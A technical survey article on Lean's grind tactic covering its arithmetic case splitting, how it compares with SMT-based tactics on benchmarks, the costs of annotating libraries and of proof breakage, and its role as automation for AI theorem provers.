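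A harder conflict arises when the bounds on a variable leave room for a fraction but not for an integer. The Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic* has an example that amounts to showing that no integers satisfy

27 ≤ 13x + 11y ≤ 30 and −10 ≤ 9x − 7y ≤ 4.

Eliminating x the way omega does gives 191 ≤ 190y ≤ 400, so y must be 2. For y = 2, the tightest bounds on x are 4/9 ≤ x ≤ 8/13, and no integer lies between them. Elimination doesn't detect this because x no longer appears in the remaining constraint.

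lia resolves such conflicts with a case split taken from Cooper's algorithm. The conflicting bounds are 9x ≥ 7y − 10 and 13x ≤ 30 − 11y. If any integer x satisfies both, then so does the smallest integer that satisfies the lower bound. For that integer, 9x = 7y − 10 + k, where k is a whole number from 0 to 8. Each value of k gives one case, with two conditions that no longer contain x:

9 divides 7y − 10 + k, and 190y ≤ 400 − 13k.

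If y = 2, then 9 must divide 4 + k, so k = 5. The inequality is then 190y ≤ 335, which is false for y = 2, and this completes the contradiction. omega's elimination step keeps only 190y ≤ 400, the weakest of the nine inequalities, and has no divisibility condition.

The option `+qlia` makes lia accept fractions, which speeds up the search. On this problem, lia then accepts y = 2 and x = 62/117, and the proof fails. The manual describes lia as complete for linear integer arithmetic without that option, although a cap on the number of steps can still stop it. Larger coefficients produce more cases, so lia sometimes reorders its variables to avoid a large split.

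Unlike omega, lia also treats a·a·b and b·a² as the same product. It can also pass the facts it derives back to the E-graph. Suppose f(x) = 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and y ≠ 1, and the goal is f(x + y) = 0. The constraints force y to be 0, but congruence closure needs the equality x = x + y before it can conclude that f(x) = f(x + y). grind finds this equality through model-based theory combination, which uses the solver's trial values to identify terms that may be equal. This technique makes the search larger, so users can switch it off.

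### What grind leaves out of an SMT solver

*LLM2SMT* (2026) explains that in most SMT solvers, a SAT solver proposes which statements are true, and specialized solvers check the proposal. If the proposal contains both a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b), the equality solver reports a conflict, and the SAT solver learns a clause from it, as CaDiCaL does. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a new SMT solver, describes how an E-graph traces each conflict back to the proposed statements that caused it.

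grind has no SAT solver. It does use backjumping, which means that after a contradiction it can skip back over case splits that had nothing to do with it. But de Moura's side-by-side comparison lists conflict analysis, the step that produces learned clauses, only for SMT solvers. Zucker, in *lean smt*, gives his impression of grind as "kind of like an SMT solver without the SAT part". Without learned clauses, grind may have to rediscover the same contradiction in many branches, which is why Lean's developers recommend bv_decide for large Boolean searches.

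The grind tactic can work directly on Lean terms. Lean has dependent types, meaning that a type can depend on a value. For instance, reading position 2 + i − 1 of an array requires a proof that 2 + i − 1 is less than the array's size. If a tactic rewrites the position as i + 1, the old proof no longer has the right type, because it is still about 2 + i − 1. Lean generates congruence theorems that adjust the proof to match the new position.

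SMT solvers have no dependent types, so a Lean tactic that calls one must translate the goal, and the translation can lose information. In *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction*, Clune, Barbosa and Avigad (2026) found such a loss in lean-auto, which translates Lean goals for other provers. It turned natural numbers into integers but did not always record that they were nonnegative, so the solver could not prove, for example, that the first number in a pair of natural numbers was at least 0. Clune and colleagues extended the translation to fix this.

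### True goals that grind fails to prove

When grind fails, it prints the facts it collected, the groups of equal terms, the lemma patterns and the values its arithmetic solvers found. These can reveal that the goal is false. In one of de Moura's examples, a program writes to an array at position i₁ and then at position i₂, and the goal is that position j has not changed. The hypotheses include i₁ ≠ j, but the user forgot to add i₂ ≠ j. grind reports i₁ = 0, i₂ = 1 and j = 1, a case in which the second write may change position j.

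Impossible values in grind's output indicate that it lacks a fact. For the true statement x·x ≥ 0, it reports x = 0 and x² = −1 because lia treats x² as an atom and has no fact ruling out negative squares.

The need for an extra lemma can be harder to anticipate. In a November 2025 post in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jovan Gerbscheid described a goal about vectors that grind could prove only when given the lemma that u − v = 0 exactly when u = v. He had assumed that grind's algebraic solvers would cover this, but Henrik Böving replied that grind had no solver for group theory at the time.

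grind can also have every fact it needs and split on the wrong one. Wang and colleagues examined 4,120 points in proof searches where grind had several splits to choose from, and tried each one. At 675 of these points, grind's own choice led to a timeout. At 97 of the 675, a different available split would have proved the goal. For the other 578, changing that one split was not enough.

Predicting the right split was difficult. At the 97 points, a random alternative worked 57% of the time, while four prediction methods worked between 30% and 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues did better by running ordinary grind first and, if it failed, briefly trying each split. This proved all 44 theorems in a test set, while grind alone proved 39. They had selected those theorems because a better split was known to exist, so the result does not show how often the method would help on ordinary goals.

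### Comparisons with tools that call other provers

In *crush*, He, Zhang and Gupta (2026) compared grind with their own tactic, also called crush, on 754 verification conditions, which are logical statements that someone must prove to show that a program meets its specification. Their tactic translates a goal for the SMT solver cvc5 and then reconstructs a proof that the kernel can check. Each call to a solver was limited to five seconds, and each use of a tactic to one million heartbeats, Lean's measure of computing effort. The times below are averages over the conditions that both tactics proved.

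| Test suite | Conditions | grind proved | crush proved | Only grind | Only crush | grind time | crush time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 20 | 16 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 5.5 ms | 371 ms |
| Cashmere | 38 | 19 | 38 | 0 | 19 | 9.8 ms | 224 ms |
| Velvet | 504 | 444 | 472 | 9 | 37 | 26 ms | 461 ms |
| PLean | 192 | 162 | 164 | 0 | 2 | 1,207 ms | 4,494 ms |
| All | 754 | 641 (85.0%) | 693 (91.9%) | 9 | 61 | | |

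grind was between about 4 and 68 times as fast. It also proved far more than two other tools that produce checked proofs: lean-smt, which replays cvc5's proofs in Lean, with 431, and Duper, a general-purpose logic prover written in Lean, with 413.

He and colleagues wrote both crush and the Curated suite, but leaving that suite out barely changes the result. Without it, grind proves 625 of 734 conditions and crush proves 674. More importantly, crush itself can use grind. If cvc5 cannot supply a usable proof, crush takes the hypotheses that cvc5 needed and has tactics such as omega and grind search for a proof from those alone. Replaying cvc5's proofs without this fallback worked for only 241 conditions. Some of grind's failures may therefore come from having too many irrelevant hypotheses. Running grind first and then crush on whatever is left makes sense in practice, and would have proved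 702 conditions.

Clune and colleagues tested grind on 9,904 theorems from Lean's libraries. Their own tactic, QuerySMT, calls cvc5 to find a proof and extracts useful intermediate facts, called hints. It then writes a Lean proof in which grind proves the hints and Duper derives the goal from them. Each tool had 30 seconds and 200,000 heartbeats per theorem, and received the lemmas used in the theorem's existing proof.

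| Tool | Integers (2,058 theorems) | Natural numbers (3,270) | Lists (4,576) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuerySMT | 840 | 892 | 749 |
| QuerySMT without hints | 472 | 627 | 708 |
| grind | 541 | 812 | 439, in a separate test |
| lean-smt | 333 | 35 | 445 |

At first, grind appeared to prove 1,458 theorems about lists. Clune and colleagues found that some of these had grind annotations and that grind was proving them by citing the theorems themselves. When they ran grind at the point in the library where each proof originally stood, the number fell to 439. lean-smt did poorly on natural numbers because it had no special support for them.

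QuerySMT's lead over grind is large for integers and small for natural numbers. QuerySMT's count is slightly too high because it includes proofs with hints that grind had not yet proved. In a separate check, grind failed to prove the full set of hints for about 5% of the problems. The test also used Lean 4.22, the first version with grind, whereas He and colleagues mostly used 4.32.2.

grind's success rate was about 25% on integers and natural numbers here, against 85% on the verification conditions. The limits were tighter, but the theorems are probably also less suited to it. Many basic facts about lists, for example, need a proof by induction, which users normally set up with another tactic before they call grind.

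In one of Clune and colleagues' examples, a function f from integers to integers never takes the same value twice and has a smallest value. The goal is to prove that f is strictly smaller at some integer x than at every other integer. Neither grind nor Duper could prove this alone in Lean 4.22. cvc5 supplied eight hints, and QuerySMT kept the three that the final proof needed, which concern inequalities between values of f. Duper could not prove these hints, but grind could. Duper then used them to prove the goal, which grind could not do even when given the hints.

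## What the tactics save and cost, for people and for AI provers

Benchmarks count the goals a tactic can prove, but a formal proof also takes human effort and computing time. Someone has to write the proof, Lean has to run its tactics whenever it compiles the file, and the kernel has to check the result. If an update to Lean or a library breaks the proof, someone has to repair it. Library authors also have to annotate lemmas before grind can find them. Replacing a manual proof with one call to grind reduces some of this work and increases other parts of it.

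| Cost | Manual proof | One call to grind |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The author spells out the steps | Often one line |
| Search | Little | Runs at every compilation |
| Checking | The kernel checks the proof term | The same, though the term may be larger |
| Repair | When a lemma or definition it uses changes | When grind or its annotations change |
| Annotation | None | Library authors mark lemmas and choose patterns |

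### The if-normalization challenge

The if-normalization challenge, posed by Leino, Merz and Shankar, shows how much grind can shorten a proof. The task is to write a function that simplifies expressions made of true, false, variables and if-then-else, and to prove it correct. The output must have the same value as the input and meet four requirements: no "if" inside the condition of another, no "if" with a constant as its condition, no "if" with two identical branches, and no path that tests a variable twice. For example, "if x then (if x then y else z) else w" must become "if x then y else w".

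De Moura's Stanford slides compare several solutions in Lean. Wojciech Nawrocki's took about 300 lines. Chris Hughes needed about 15 lines of manual proof along with Aesop, another search tactic. With grind, the proof is one line:

```lean
fun_induction normalize with grind +locals
```

Here `fun_induction` splits the theorem into one goal for each case of the function `normalize` and supplies an induction hypothesis for each recursive call. grind then proves the goals. The option `+locals` lets grind unfold the definitions in the file, such as the one for a redundant "if". `normalize` keeps a table of the variables it has already tested, and grind gets its facts about tables from annotated lemmas in Lean's standard library.

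The one line leaves out some of the work. The author has to find a statement strong enough for the induction, which here includes the claim that no variable in the table appears in the output. The author also has to convince Lean that the function terminates, although one of its cases makes the expression longer. That case replaces

if (if a then b else c) then t else e

with

if a then (if b then t else e) else (if c then t else e),

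which contains t and e twice. The solution measures expressions in a way that counts conditions double. A constant has size 0, a variable has size 1, and "if i then t else e" has size 2|i| + max(|t|, |e|) + 1. If m is the larger of |t| and |e|, the replacement reduces the size from 4|a| + 2 max(|b|, |c|) + m + 3 to 2|a| + 2 max(|b|, |c|) + m + 2. The expression therefore shrinks by 2|a| + 1, and the recursion must end. grind does not invent such a measure.

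The proof also still works after changes that would break many longer proofs. The table is a hash map, and de Moura could replace it with a tree map without changing the proof. A manual proof would typically name lemmas about hash maps, and someone would have to replace each one. grind uses whichever annotated lemmas match the terms in the goal, and the library has corresponding lemmas for both structures.

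### Adoption

By February 2026, according to de Moura, Mathlib used grind about 3,400 times, with 28% fewer lines of code on average. He also counted about 500 uses each in CSLib (a library of formalized computer science), the Prime Number Theorem project and Terence Tao's *Analysis I*. Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems according to the slides for a June talk (Lean 2026), which works out to roughly one use of grind for every 80 theorems.

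The 28% figure comes from one of grind's developers and probably overstates how much a typical proof would shrink. People are most likely to switch to grind where it makes a proof shorter, so the average is little evidence about the proofs they left alone. Even so, 28% is far less than a reduction from 300 lines to one.

Line counts leave out the time people spend on failed attempts. In *grind failures*, Stoll (2025) reported using grind 80 times in one formalization, about once every eight lines. He found that it already worked quite well for "obvious" steps, but that it was hard to predict what would work. For example, grind proved h·t > 0 when given the lemma that a product of positive numbers is positive, but failed to prove t/h > 0 when given the matching lemma for division.

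### Running the search

It is unclear how grind affects Mathlib's build times. Iván Renison asked about this after Morrison's talk at Lean Together 2026, and nobody in the discussion answered. A single call often takes only milliseconds, but its proof can be large. For example, grind solves the quantum algebra problem in milliseconds with a proof of more than 20,000 terms, according to *Teaching AI to Configure Proof Automation in Lean* (de Moura, 2025).

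In software verification, the steps around the tactic can take longer than the tactic itself. Andres Erbsen of Google showed this with a small program that repeats two assignments n times. According to Lean's June slides, verification time grew faster than the program's length under Lean's standard tactic framework. Under a new framework, SymM, it grew in proportion to the length up to n = 1,000. SymM is designed to reuse grind's work across verification conditions that start from the same facts.

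Velvet, a program verifier written in Lean, used to run about three times slower than Dafny, an established verifier. In preliminary results after it moved to SymM, Velvet was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

### Annotating libraries

De Moura calls annotating Mathlib "a monumental task". Marking every true lemma would not work, because a bad annotation slows down every later proof that matches its pattern. In December 2025, a CSLib test flagged a lemma about automata because a single use of it triggered more than 100 further lemma instances. Chou (2025, *Excessive grind?*) tried other patterns without success, then removed the annotations from the lemmas causing the problem and named those lemmas in the grind calls that needed them.

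Chris Henson, a CSLib contributor, described a routine for shortening proofs in a thread started by Chou (2025), *OmegaSequence.flatten*. Henson first writes everything without grind annotations, then works backwards from the end of each branch, looking for manual steps that grind can replace. Since this means writing the longer proof first, the benefit comes later, when people read and maintain the shorter one.

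The work of annotating lemmas is easier to justify when many people use the result. The standard library's developers annotated its hash map lemmas once, and every later proof about hash maps can use them. For libraries without annotations, the option `grind +suggestions` selects lemmas that might be relevant.

### Breakage and saved scripts

A proof by grind can break when the tactic's implementation or the annotations available to it change. When CSLib moved to a release candidate of Lean 4.29 in February 2026, a proof made up of four calls to grind stopped working. In *Questions about `grind`*, Chou (2026) described having to replace it with a detailed manual proof and a separate lemma. A few months earlier, in *possible grind regression?*, Testa (2025) had posted a goal that grind used to prove but now failed on because of an irrelevant hypothesis.

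There is little evidence on how often grind proofs break. In the discussion of Morrison's talk, Henson said that they break occasionally and that the problem had been "relatively limited". Henson called this experience anecdotal and took some of the blame for expecting too much of the tactic.

The command `grind?` runs grind and prints a script of the steps that led to the proof, which the user can save in place of the original call. The script does not depend on the library's annotations, so changing them should not break it. `bv_decide?` does something similar with SAT certificates.

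These scripts use grind's interactive mode, which the Lean (2025) release notes introduced with version 4.25 in November 2025. People can also write them by hand. One of de Moura's examples proves (cos x + sin x)² = 2 cos x sin x + 1:

```lean
grind =>
  instantiate only [trig_identity]
  ring
```

The script has `grind` apply a single trigonometric lemma and then run the ring solver. The drawback of being this specific is that a script naming lemmas about hash maps would presumably fail if the hash map were replaced with a tree map, and its author would have to run `grind?` again.

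In the CSLib case, Chou went back to the earlier version of Lean, where the four `grind` calls still worked, and ran `grind?` to find out which lemmas they used. `grind?` exceeded its limit on computing effort, even after Chou raised the limit fivefold, so trying to save a script before the update would not have helped.

### Tactics as calculators for AI

AI provers write proofs with the same tactics as people. In his Stanford slides, de Moura calls omega, bv_decide and grind "the calculator for proofs". In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, he compares tactics to moves in a game and argues that powerful ones matter more as AI does more of the proving. If one move replaces fifty, the prover has fewer decisions to make and a smaller space to search. It also makes proofs shorter, which he expects to make them better training data for the next prover.

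A calculation with a hypothetical success rate shows why this could matter. Suppose a prover gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| | 50 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 8% | 77% |
| One retry after a failed step | 88% | 99% |

With one attempt per step, the shorter proof is about ten times as likely to succeed. A single retry raises the success rate per step to 99.75% and removes most of the difference. Real provers can retry many times, since Lean reports invalid steps immediately.

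Retries help less when a step is valid but does not help complete the proof. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) warns that AI provers may keep such steps and get stuck in a branch that is harder or impossible to prove. The paper's prover works in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. It first tries CoqHammer, an automated prover, on each subgoal and calls a language model only if CoqHammer fails.

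### Evidence from AI provers

A proper test of the calculator argument would run the same AI prover on the same theorems with the same computing budget, once with grind and once without. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test for Lean. *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers* (2025) comes close in Rocq. It ran an AI agent with and without CoqHammer, but mainly to test lemmas extracted from a language model. These lemmas helped the agent prove more theorems with fewer tokens, which supports putting effort into lemmas but does not measure the value of grind.

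De Moura points to the results of AI provers that used Lean at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level in 2024, and in 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold and ByteDance's Seed-Prover silver. De Moura's January slides show AlphaProof relying on automation. The moves they list include `simp_all`, which simplifies the goal and hypotheses, and `nlinarith`, which proves nonlinear inequalities.

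They are not evidence for grind or bv_decide, though, because bv_decide came out after the 2024 Olympiad and grind after the 2025 one. Models trained mostly on older Lean code will also have seen few examples of grind, so they may underuse it.

AI provers may underuse older automation too. De Moura complained in December 2025 that they "often bypass powerful automation tactics" and write long manual proofs instead. The mathematician Heather Macbeth (2025) favours proofs with a few steps, each calling a standard algorithm, and had likewise seen few AI-generated Lean proofs in that style.

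More recent evidence, however, shows that AI provers can use automation heavily. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared Mathlib with 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs. OpenAI's proof terms were longer, mostly because the proofs called more automation. The comparison covers only one company's AI-written proofs and does not examine grind separately.

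A call to grind takes one line in a file but may produce a very long proof term. De Moura's point about training data concerns the text that a model learns from, whereas Aryal measured the terms that the kernel checks. More automation can therefore shorten the text while lengthening the terms.

Some of the excess length comes from how the AI organizes its proofs rather than from automation, so better tactics would not fix it. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and reused it. Among proofs that called no automation, Mathlib's achieved 86% of the possible reduction and OpenAI's only 55%.

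*NanoProof* (2026), an open AI prover for Lean, shortens its proofs by removing redundant tactics before learning from them. In one representative training run, it could simplify 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. This figure does not show whether the simplification made the prover better.

### Putting machine learning inside grind

AI can also work inside a tactic. Wang and colleagues first tested grind by itself on 1,484 problems from NUMINA, a collection of mathematics problems. It proved 76, or 5.1%. Given the lemmas from known proofs, it proved 83. It solved 27 new problems but failed on 20 that it had solved before, because the lemmas added too many new facts to the search.

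Most of the remaining failures came from a missing idea, such as an intermediate claim or a construction, rather than a missing lemma that grind could look up. This supports having an AI prover supply the ideas and grind handle the routine steps.

Wang and colleagues then tried to improve two of grind's internal choices. For E-matching, they trained a small neural network to predict whether a lemma instance would appear in the finished proof, and discarded unpromising instances. With this filter, grind ran about 5% faster on 855 theorems kept out of training and proved 833 of them instead of 831. It gained three nearly identical theorems about square roots and lost one other. Training on twenty times as much data did not help.

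Wang and colleagues proved five more theorems in their test set by trying out the available case splits only after ordinary grind had failed. When they tried out the splits on every proof, they gained the same five theorems but failed to prove two that ordinary grind could.

These trials use no machine learning. Wang and colleagues think their prediction models failed because a bad split can be recognized only during the search, when the number of facts grows rapidly. They suggest using machine learning to decide when a trial is worth running and which split to try first.

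### Whether strong AI makes the tactics unnecessary

If AI can write and repair long proofs quickly, it may not matter much whether one tactic replaces fifty steps. Recent projects give this view some support. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) cites Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days. Lean's June slides describe a 39,000-line verification of part of the Move programming language, in which Claude handled proof repair and routine cases. It took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. This was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that AI can reduce the time spent repairing proofs as well as writing them.

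De Moura replies that AI can do routine calculations, but less efficiently and reliably than a decision procedure. He compares using AI for them to using it "to multiply big numbers". He expects AI to choose the lemmas and the overall strategy while tactics do the low-level work.

This reply is most convincing for bv_decide. A hard problem about machine words may need an enormous search with no structure for a language model to exploit, so even a very capable AI would do better to call a SAT solver. The case for grind is weaker, because a strong AI could often write out the missing steps itself. Using grind would mainly save work and keep the proof readable for people.

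Tan, who values readability, wrote a library without AI and then added an AI-written disproof of one further case. Tan criticizes many AI-written formalizations as "write-only", but uses grind in the revised proof. In one step, Tan shows that no proper subset of four large numbers adds up to zero by going through the possible subsets and using grind on each one.

AI could also take over the annotation work. De Moura proposes training models to predict annotations and rewarding them when grind can re-prove more of an existing library with fewer lemma instances. He also proposes a harder test, in which a model would have to match an expert at annotating a library it has never seen.
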